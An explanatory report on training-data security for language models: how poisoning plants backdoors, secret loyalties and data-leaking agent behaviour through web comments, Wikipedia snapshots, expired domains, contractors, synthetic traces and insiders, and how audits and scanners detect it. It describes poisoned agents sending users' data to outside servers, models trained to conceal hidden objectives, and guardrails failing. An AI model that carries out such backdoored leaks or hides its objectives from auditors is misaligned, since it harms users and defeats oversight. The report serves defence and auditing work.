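# Privacy and provenance of AI training data as a security problem

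## Training data, its secrecy and its records

A machine-learning system acquires its behaviour from training data. For a large language model, which underlies chatbots and coding assistants, this data is mostly text, including web pages, books, program code, and sample conversations that show how to answer. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts or reproduces such text well. Programmers do not write the system's behaviour directly, so anyone who can alter the data can alter the system. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with American, British, Australian and New Zealand partners, treats this as the basic reason for securing training data. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to make the model behave as an attacker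 wants. It can create a backdoor, unwanted behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is present.

A developer trains a model, a deployer (such as a hospital or bank) uses it, and an auditor examines it for tampering. Usually only the developer has seen the training data.

### From web page to deployed model

Few developers describe in any detail how they assemble their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, is an exception. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of language models released with their data, code and intermediate versions, so that others can trace the data through the whole development process.

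Collecting web data begins with a crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 releases of Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. Site owners, anyone who can edit a wiki or post a comment, and anyone who buys a lapsed domain can change the data at this point. Common Crawl stores each page with its address and capture date, but these do not show who wrote the text. Anyone can inspect the archive. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), however, describes a model whose web data came partly from third-party crawl providers, and OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot. Outsiders cannot look up what these private crawls captured.

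Other data arrives under contract. A publisher may license its archive, and data-work companies recruit people to write or judge answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, such workers choose between competing responses and test the models adversarially. The supplier's staff and the workers can change the data. They are a much smaller group than the public, but their output goes more or less straight into training. The natural records are contracts, written instructions and delivered files, which outsiders rarely get. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosures and found that only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

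Filtering then removes most of what the crawler collected. Ettinger and colleagues discarded spam, adult sites, non-English pages and badly formed text, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages reduced the total to 9.7 billion, and the final training mix drew on 3.15 billion, roughly one in eighty of the original documents. Some of the rules have unexpected consequences for security. The team kept the most recently crawled version from each group of near-identical pages, so if somebody slightly changes an old page, the changed version is likely to survive. The team also trained a classifier to score pages for quality and repeated the high scorers in the mix, which gives a well-written malicious page more weight than a clumsy one. The engineers who write the rules and whoever supplied the classifier's training examples control this stage.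 The record consists of code and document counts. Olmo's are public, whereas the Beam developers extracted text with a proprietary parser that outsiders cannot rerun.

Pretraining, the longest stage of training, teaches the model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then went through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-and-answer text. By this point the files are in the developer's own storage, and only employees with the right permissions, or intruders who have obtained those permissions, can alter them. An auditor would want an exact log of which documents were used in training. Even the Olmo release doesn't quite provide this, because the published mixes are reconstructions of the data that the training runs sampled.

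In post-training, the developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains the model on worked examples, then on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and finally through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for success. These datasets are far smaller than the pretraining corpus and directly affect how the model responds to users. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of the text itself, so an attacker would be more interested in the problems and the scoring rule than in any stored document.

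Much of the data at every stage is now synthetic, or generated by other models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists three named earlier OpenAI models as sources, along with unnamed specialised internal and third-party models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also mentions synthetic data from models that are not on the market. A fault in a generating model can pass to the model trained on its output, and an investigator tracing the fault would need both models' data records.

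After a model is deployed, its conversations with users can become training data for later models. Anthropic may train on the chats and coding sessions of people who allow it or who send feedback, and on data derived from its employees' use of internal models. OpenAI may use interactions with ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, subject to users' settings. An ordinary account holder can therefore contribute, if only slightly, to the next model. The service's logs record who wrote what, but they are full of personal information and stay inside the company. The NSA advises developers to repeat their checks whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. Outsiders cannot easily tell when that happens. OpenAI states that its description of the data for GPT-6 Astra also applies to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so readers cannot see what data any one release added.

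### Confidentiality, integrity and provenance

"Secure" data can mean several things. Confidentiality means that people without authorisation cannot see the data, and integrity means that nobody has changed it without authorisation. Provenance is the data's history: where it came from, who handled it and what they did to it before training. A provenance record is a written or machine-readable account of that history, and it may be wrong. The US intelligence community's definition of data integrity, which the NSA adopts, is broader and includes provenance among the grounds for trusting data. Separating the terms makes it easier to see how one property can fail while another holds.

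Suppose a company building an assistant for hospitals buys 1,000 questions and answers about medicine doses from a contractor. The company encrypts the file and allows only three employees to open it. If one of the contractor's workers secretly changed twenty of the answers before delivery, the data is poisoned even though it remains confidential. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) argues that access controls and encryption work well against theft and leaks but do not adequately protect against poisoning.

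Now suppose that nobody tampered with the answers, but the company left the file on a public server by mistake. Anyone can read it, but every dose is still as originally written. Or suppose the file is secret and unaltered, but its complete records falsely credit each answer to a licensed pharmacist when the contractor had a chatbot write them all. Even an accurate record that an answer came from a certain web forum doesn't show whether the forum had the dose right.

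### Hashes and digital signatures

Almost every proposal for protecting training data uses two tools from cryptography. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single digit in the file produces an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that produces the same string.

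Developers already hash training data on a large scale, mostly for routine tasks such as removing duplicates. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a dataset whose makers hashed 184.9 billion web documents with SHA-256 and kept one document for each distinct hash, which left 41.4 billion. The Beam developers did the same with MD5, an older method, and reduced 245 billion pages to 97 billion. The choice of method hardly matters for finding duplicates, but it matters for security because researchers have long known how to prepare two different files with the same MD5 hash. A dishonest supplier could prepare such a pair, submit the harmless file for approval and deliver the other.

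A hash protects a file only from the moment somebody calculates it. If the hospital company hashes its 1,000 answers on delivery, it can detect any later change, but not the twenty bad answers that were already there. A hash is also no use against an intruder who can replace both the file and the stored hash. A digital signature addresses this second problem. The signer uses a private key, in effect a very long secret number, to compute a mark from the file's hash, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the mark. A valid signature shows that whoever held the private key approved exactly that file. It does not show whether they read the file first or had stolen the key.

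This scheme works poorly for crawled web pages. As the NSA points out, no curator approved an original version to hash, and legitimate pages change constantly and without limit. A developer can hash the copy its crawler captured to protect it from then on, but still won't know what happened to the page before the crawl.

### Why developers keep the data secret

Protecting personal information is probably the reason for secrecy that outsiders find easiest to accept. Web crawls collect names, addresses and medical histories, and people tell chatbots about their debts and illnesses. Developers try to remove such material, and OpenAI (2025), for example, excludes sites that mainly aggregate personal information. Removing it is hard because, as Ettinger and colleagues note, a conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, though only the paper was meant for the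 public. For their collection of academic PDFs, they used one language model to check the first page of each document for sensitive details and a smaller one to classify the type of document from its first 5,000 characters, and they removed 4.9% of the files as a result. Both models could miss sensitive details that appear only on a later page. A developer that publishes its corpus also publishes whatever the filter missed, and a company holding its customers' conversations has more to lose from that than a non-profit working from public documents.

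The mix of training data also has commercial value. To decide how much of each kind of text to include, the Olmo team trained many small trial models on different mixtures, measured how each performed, and calculated the best proportions from the results. A rival that obtained those proportions could use them without paying for the experiments. Wan and colleagues make this argument about competition for computing resources rather than for data, but it applies to data too.

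They point to copyright litigation, which gives companies a motive to disclose as little as possible about their training data. Anthropic settled one such case, brought by authors, for $1.5 billion. A detailed list of sources may be useful to an auditor, but potential claimants can also use it as evidence, and licensing contracts may forbid disclosing it. Some jurisdictions now require developers to publish a summary of their training data, which gives much less detail than a list of sources.

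The remaining reason for secrecy is security. An attacker who knows a filter's rules can write text that passes it. Olmo's quality classifier is public, so anybody can score a page before posting it and revise until the score is high. This risk is real but limited. It is a reason to withhold thresholds and classifiers, but a much weaker reason to withhold the names of suppliers or the amount of data from each. Such secrecy is also fragile, since a patient attacker can learn something about a filter by watching what later models have absorbed. Wan and colleagues discuss the same worry about a different subject, the measures companies use to prevent theft of their models, and conclude that the level of disclosure they ask for would cause little or no loss of security. Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information, both disclosed enough about these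 measures to receive credit.

### Relying on the developer's word

The secrecy that protects the people in the data and hides the filters' weak points from attackers also prevents deployers and auditors from checking whether anyone has tampered with the data. People can reasonably disagree about how much secrecy the reasons above justify. Wan and colleagues found that 13 companies met an average of 15% of the criteria for disclosing basic properties of training data, such as its size and composition. Eight met none of these criteria, while IBM met all of them. They conclude that organisational choice explains much of the difference. This seems right but incomplete, because IBM's model cost about $10 million to build, and a company with far more invested may see the risks differently.

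The leading developers publish little that an auditor can use. Anthropic describes the data for Fable 5.1 in a single paragraph, as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material. OpenAI goes further for GPT-6 Astra and lists its sources by category, but it gives the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens and doesn't name its private suppliers. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review of 80 such summaries by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, also found vagueness and incompleteness.

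The NSA recommends that deployers ask developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. Because this covers only known material, a developer could sign in good faith without realizing that somebody had poisoned the data. Deployers also can't easily follow up a warning from elsewhere if the training data is unpublished. If an investigator discovered tampered pages in one release of Common Crawl, anyone could search the published Olmo 3 data for them. A hospital using GPT-6 Astra could establish that the model had learned from Common Crawl, but would have to ask OpenAI whether the training data included those pages.

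## How tampered data gets into a training set

A large training set contains billions of documents, and most attackers could hope to place only a tiny number among them. An experiment published in October 2025 cast serious doubt on the idea that attacks get harder as training sets grow. That idea came from expressing the danger as a percentage, as researchers used to do. If an attacker needed to control 0.1% of the text, for example, they would have to place more text every time developers enlarged their training sets.

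### How many documents an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained every combination three times. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary prose, a trigger phrase and then random tokens. If the poisoning worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

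The backdoor's effect was measured by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably damaged output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise passed 200 in models of every size by the end of training, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. That may be because larger models learn more from each example.

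The same pattern appeared in post-training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The figure of 250, however, comes from tests of one crude backdoor in models of at most 13 billion parameters. Other behaviours may need more documents. Further training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor. In a separate test on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. They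 also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text of three models, then used clean data to train each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, did so for 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. Both figures count a prompt as a success if the agent ran the program at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues argue that this generous measure is justified because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times.

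Hu and colleagues used 100 billion tokens of text, so 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted. Some effect remained at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used. A few hundred documents might therefore be enough to plant a dangerous backdoor that works occasionally, but the 92.7% figure comes from a test with far more tampered text.

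### Public web pages

An attacker doesn't need to own a website to put text on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment left on somebody else's page would end up in a training set. They examined 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release and detected comment systems on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved copies, leaving the live sites alone. The software that converts pages to plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed filters taken from the Olmo pipeline. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that any one attempt succeeds:

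0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. It may be harder than they suggest, because the 3.4% is the share of pages with a detectable comment system, and moderators and spam filters would stop some of the comments. An attacker cannot use advertisements, because their content does not appear in the plain text that crawlers save.

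To test the effect of such comments, Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or the reverse. The pretrained models picked up the preference. Clean post-training then removed more of it from larger models, leaving about 40% of the effect at 65 million parameters and less than 15% at 709 million. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, as the success rate of the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Perhaps ordinary post-training examples counteract a general preference but leave a backdoor intact because they almost never contain the trigger. This is only a guess, since the experiments also differ in model size and in the amount of poison.

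Checking a page's web address doesn't establish who wrote each part of the page. A page on a respected newspaper's site may end with three paragraphs written by a visitor. A developer would need to separate visitors' text from the publisher's before deciding how far to trust each.

Wikipedia records who made each edit and when, and its editors usually revert vandalism within minutes. But training sets use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, which preserve whatever was on each page when it was copied. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that the snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, leaving editors too little time to revert the change. Using 18 months of editing records, the researchers estimated that malicious edits could enter 6.5% of English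 articles in a snapshot. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. The researchers made no edits, and they acknowledge that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these rates.

Users of the snapshot have no evidence that each edit survived review. Carlini and colleagues proposed delaying the snapshot's release and first applying corrections from trusted editors. By their figures, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

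### Datasets distributed as lists of links

Several large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses and captions, because distributing the pictures themselves would create problems of copyright, privacy and storage. Each user then downloads the pictures, sometimes years later. If the owner of a domain has stopped paying for it by then, anyone can buy it and choose what later users receive under the original captions.

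Carlini and colleagues studied ten such datasets. Using domain prices from July 2023, they estimated that a buyer could control at least 0.01% of each for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, that is about 40,000 images. In a simulation on their own computers, replacing only 1,000 images made the trained model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts. Even new datasets were exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release in August 2022, lapsed domains costing less than $1,000 in total already accounted for 0.1% of its images.

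The researchers also bought some of the domains, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Users could not confirm that they had received the same file as the maintainer. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, who then added image hashes to six datasets. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. But three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release, including Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, came without hashes. Language models trained on Common Crawl are less exposed to this attack because the archive stores the pages themselves.

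### Shared repositories

Developers also take ready-made datasets from public repositories. The largest, Hugging Face, hosts more than 100,000 datasets, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats unrestricted access to them as a significant security risk. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* points out that an attacker could contribute poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers already trust. The account name and upload date show who posted a file, but not who wrote each example, which older datasets it was copied from, or whether anybody reviewed the latest changes.

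The same repositories distribute trained models, and a developer who builds on one inherits the effects of training data that the developer may never see. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) further trained models that had a backdoor on thousands of clean examples. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in a test of airline customer service and almost always in a test of web browsing. Half of the examples used to plant the customer-service backdoor were poisoned, so a backdoor planted with a smaller share might fade sooner. Still, developers who train on clean data also need a provenance record for the model they start from.

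*Trained to betray*, a November 2026 Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, warns that for coding agents, poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to remote code execution. This means an attacker can run programs on someone else's computer.

### Contractors and annotators

Hu and colleagues assumed that post-training data is usually private and safe. But Souly and colleagues noted that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply it, although few researchers have studied how practical this would be.

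Boisvert and colleagues tested what would happen if an attacker posed as a data supplier. The training examples were traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and how it responded. In the poisoned traces, the agent responded to a harmless-looking trigger by sending a user's confidential information to an outside server. The researchers report that poisoning as little as 2% of the traces made the trained agent leak such information with over 80% success.

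The compromised agents also did their ordinary work better than the models they started from, so a buyer who tested only performance would have been satisfied. The agents learned useful skills from most of the traces, so this improvement does not show that the poisoned ones helped. Measuring the poison's effect on performance would require a comparison with an agent trained on the clean traces alone.

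Automated screening did little to help. The tools that Boisvert and colleagues used to check the data flagged poisoned traces about as often as clean ones, or less often. Guardrail models, which monitor an agent's inputs and outputs, also failed to stop most of the leaks. Agents normally call outside services, and the call was harmful only in light of what the user had asked for.

A buyer would need to know who produced each trace and have someone independent compare the actions in it with the task. A supplier's digital signature on the delivered file would provide neither. Annotators who only choose the better of two answers need similar checks, since Souly and colleagues cite earlier research on planting backdoors through such preference data.

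### Synthetic data

A developer who distrusts outside suppliers may generate the traces in-house. Commonly, a powerful "teacher" model carries out tasks on websites or with software tools, and a cheaper model learns from the resulting traces. Boisvert and colleagues found that an attacker can poison this process without access to the developer's files. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or in a tool's output, the teacher follows them, and the resulting trace enters the training set as an example of good work.

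In the tool-use test, tampering of this kind affected 200 of 4,000 traces, and the trained agent then leaked data every time the trigger appeared. In the web-browsing test, it affected 1,242 of about 54,000 traces, or 2.3%, and the attack succeeded about 92% of the time. The developer could truthfully record that its own teacher model had produced every trace. To be useful for security, the provenance record would also have to list the pages and tool outputs that the teacher processed and who controlled them.

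Developers also use models to rewrite web pages into cleaner training text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Rewriting would therefore offer some protection against the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, but much less against ordinary-sounding falsehoods. It also removes the original wording that an investigator could have searched for, so each rewritten passage needs a link to its source.

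### Insiders

An employee who can write to the training files, or an intruder using that employee's account, can bypass the crawler, the filters and the supplier checks. A few hundred documents among billions could be enough for a simple backdoor, whoever inserts them. Carlini and colleagues state that their defences, including hashes, assume honest maintainers and an untampered list of links.

Organizations often don't keep a log of every change to their training data that the person making the change cannot edit, or require a second person to approve each change. Such a log would also limit the damage when tampering is discovered late. Banerjee, who writes on AI policy, imagines a company learning after nine months that its coding agent was compromised. By then the agent has written nearly all new code, and nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code. A company in that position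 would at least want to know which model versions had learned from the altered files.

### Reported cases

There is much less evidence of real attacks than evidence that attacks are possible. Carlini and colleagues looked for expired domains that had changed owners and begun to serve different images. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found no malicious domain in LAION-400M, although they could inspect only a few thousand of the more than four million domains with altered images.

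The best-known claims about language models concern jailbreaks, texts written to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules. According to reports in 2025, jailbreaks posted online by a pseudonymous enthusiast called Pliny the Liberator had entered the training data of DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4, so that a short phrase could trigger them. This is plausible but not established. Both chatbots could search the web, so they may instead have found the text online during the conversation. Repeating the test with search switched off would help separate the two explanations. Even if the models did learn the text in training, this could have happened without anyone planning it, because people copy popular jailbreaks from site to site to use them, and crawlers collect the copies.

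It is similarly unclear how much training data contributes when chatbots repeat claims from the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Some answers linked to the network's articles, which suggests the claims came from live search more than from training. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, writing in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, found such claims in only 5% of the answers they collected. They attributed these answers to a shortage of reliable pages about obscure subjects, which left the chatbots with little else to find. The network publishes so much that some of its pages have probably entered training sets too, but neither study isolates the effect of training.

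Some activists tamper with data deliberately, though their effect on models is uncertain. The tool Nightshade lets artists alter their pictures to disrupt image generators trained on them. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which a small number of these pictures significantly changed a generator's output, but these were controlled tests, not observations of a commercial product. Poison Fountain, a campaign launched in early 2026, asks website owners to feed corrupted material to AI crawlers. How much of this material reaches a model will depend partly on its form. Results from Graf and colleagues suggest that a developer who rewrites web pages would remove most of the nonsense but keep many of the plausible errors.

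## What investigators can find with and without the training data

DeepSeek published R1's parameters but not its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether Pliny's jailbreaks were in it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats the case as a successful poisoning attack. That explanation would be very hard to sustain if a search of the data found no jailbreaks, but if the search did find some, an investigator would still have to show that they caused the behaviour.

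### Four levels of access

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that auditors also need white-box access to the parameters and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access to materials such as code, documentation and training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, put parameters and training data in a single level because a developer investigating its own model has both. Outsiders often have only the parameters, so separating the two is useful. Access to training data with provenance records is a fourth level.

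In the earlier hospital example, a contractor's worker altered twenty of the assistant's training answers. Suppose the assistant now recommends a dangerous dose of one drug, but only when the question mentions a certain clinic.

An auditor with black-box access could ask about hundreds of drugs and get a correct answer every time, because the auditor would not think to mention the clinic. If a doctor stumbles on the fault, the auditor can reproduce it but cannot easily trace its source. The hospital can help a little because it holds the assistant's instructions, its logs and the documents it looks up, and can check them for the wrong dose. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the developer may also update the model without notice, after which outsiders cannot repeat the test.

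An auditor who has the parameters can keep an exact copy of the model and run it as often as necessary. They can compare it with an earlier version, watch its internal calculations, and search for words that make those calculations change abruptly. With luck, this turns up the clinic's name, but it does not reveal who planted the behaviour or how.

With the training data, the auditor can search for examples that mention both the drug and the clinic, find the altered answers, and have the developer retrain the model without them. The developer could also have looked for such answers before training, when removing them would have taken almost no effort.

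Provenance records would connect the altered answers to one employee of one supplier. The auditor could then examine everything else that person wrote and find out which other models were trained on it. If the developer hashed the data when training began, the auditor could also check that the files received are the ones used in training. Without that hash, the developer could hand over a clean copy, perhaps unknowingly, if an insider had tampered only with the version used in training.

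*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which surveyed the field as of December 2025, found that most outside evaluators had black-box access, meaning they could use a model only by sending it queries through the developer's software interface (API). A few government institutes had tested deeper access.

### Questioning the model

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how well black-box methods work when an auditor does not know what to look for. They trained versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model, to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. They then audited the models with five levels of prior knowledge. At level 1, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At level 2, the auditor also knew that the objective might be a secret loyalty to somebody. Level 3 added the circumstances that activate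 the loyalty. At level 4, the auditor knew the politician's identity but not those circumstances. At level 5, the auditor knew everything.

The researchers applied five fixed tests, such as asking the model outright about its loyalties, writing the start of its answer for it, and letting it write the user's side of a conversation. Each test used ten prompts, each repeated three times. At levels 1 to 3, the tests produced no detections in 3,150 responses from the seven trained models. Knowing the politician's name helped, but the best detection rate was only 17% (5 of 30 responses).

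Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, could not reliably tell trained models from untrained ones at levels 1 to 3 either. At level 5, the researchers read the conversations themselves and found that appearing to favour the politician was a poor sign that a model had been trained to do so. The smallest trained model favoured the politician in 40% of conversations, but the same model without the training appeared to do so in 70%. An auditor who already suspects a particular loyalty therefore still needs a clean model for comparison and matched tests with other politicians' names.

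These models were unusually hard to audit because, as Lamerton and Roger acknowledge, the loyalty did not activate reliably in conversations unlike those used in training. That also makes the loyalty less useful to an attacker. Even so, the results are evidence against a judgment in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), published four months earlier, that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models. That judgment may hold for a loyalty that always affects the model's behaviour, but it does not seem to hold for one that appears only in narrow circumstances.

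Black-box methods did much better in a larger test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, another open model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, its guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time. The best result, 58.0%, came from a black-box tool in which a second model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered the target's internal calculations never did as well overall, although on one group of models they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.

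Many of the planted behaviours were easier to notice than a backdoor. Flattery, for instance, shows up in ordinary conversation without a trigger. The agent also worked from the premise that every model had a hidden behaviour, so it never had to decide whether a model was clean, as a hospital or bank usually must. The white-box tools performed poorly, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often underused them or failed to separate useful signals from noise. A skilled person might get more out of the same tools, but access to the parameters does not guarantee a better audit.

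### Scanning the parameters for a trigger

A model's parameters are most useful when an auditor is looking for a specific kind of tampering. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that looks for backdoors in a model's files. The scanner can work without the training data or any prior idea of the trigger because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and can be made to repeat them.

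The scanner first gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with nothing after it, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. Much of the resulting text resembles training examples, and some of it contains the trigger. The scanner then collects the strings that recur most often and tries pieces of them as candidate triggers, placing each in front of a few ordinary questions. In simplified form, it gives each candidate a score:

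score = average over the questions of (γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D)

Here A is how much attention the model gives the candidate while processing the question, H is the unpredictability of the model's output, and D measures how probable its usual answer remains. The Greek letters are weights. A real trigger tends to lower A, H and D, because the model processes it almost separately from the question and then produces the attacker's output instead of its own. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates substantially changes the model's answers.

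The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model produce one fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Anyone scanning the thousands of models in a public repository would want a much tighter estimate of the false-alarm rate.

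The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the attacker had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, where poisoned examples make up a sizeable part of a small dataset. A model may memorise 250 documents less thoroughly when they are scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining text. The scanner is also designed for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was a manner of speaking, an obsession with a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This tested the scanner's starting assumption but not the whole scanner, which samples text in a more varied way.

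Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. Outside investigators cannot use it on a model they can reach only through an API, so most of the leading commercial systems can be scanned only by their developers.

### How much the data helps

The best-known evidence for giving auditors more access comes from a 2025 exercise at Anthropic. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, those three had the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

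This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but the winning teams also had the parameters, so we cannot tell how much the data alone contributed. Only one team worked without either, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) later had AI agents play the same game and found that the keys to winning were interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations, and tools that search the training data by meaning.

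Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, came closer to separating the two. They studied services that let customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data, which some customers might use to remove the model's safeguards. An AI agent audited eight maliciously fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each, with different sets of tools. The agent never saw the models' parameters, so the study compares black-box access with and without the fine-tuning data. The table shows the share of audits that flagged malicious models when the threshold was set so that about 1% of audits flagged harmless ones.

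| What the agent could do | Malicious models detected |
|---|---|
| Question the models | 1.4% |
| Run a standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Read the data and question the models | 20.3% |
| Read the data, question the models and adapt the harmful requests to what it had read | 47.7% |
| Use all the tools, including automatic summaries of the whole dataset | 56.2% |

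The training data was useful mainly because the agent could learn from it what to ask. One set of models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a secret code, but refused the same requests in plain English. After reading three training examples, the agent worked out the code, used it to write a harmful question, and got a harmful answer. It would hardly ever have found this behavior by questioning the models without the data.

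The exact percentages are sensitive to the false-alarm limit. With only 100 audits of harmless models, a 1% limit allows a single false alarm. At that limit, taking away the agent's ability to run small programs cut the detection rate from 56.2% to 4.2%, but when Egler and colleagues allowed 5% false alarms, it made almost no difference (60.1% against 59.5%). Reading the data still worked better than only questioning the models at the 5% limit, detecting 43.1% against 6.9%. Repeating the audit also helped. A supervising agent that reviewed ten separate audits caught 49.4% of malicious models with no false alarms, using only the data and ordinary questions.

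Lamerton and Roger also had a language model read their training data. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and asked the model to rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, 3 of the 5 highest-rated conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125%, 1 of 3 was.

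These counts are so small that a result of 1 in 3 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 79%. They also measure how many of the alarms were correct, not how much of the poison the reader found. A random 100 conversations from the first mixture would contain about 12 poisoned ones, and the reader probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of those. Still, one correct alarm is enough to show an investigator what kind of poison to search for, whereas the 3,150 responses to the black-box tests gave no clue.

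### Looking for 250 documents in a billion

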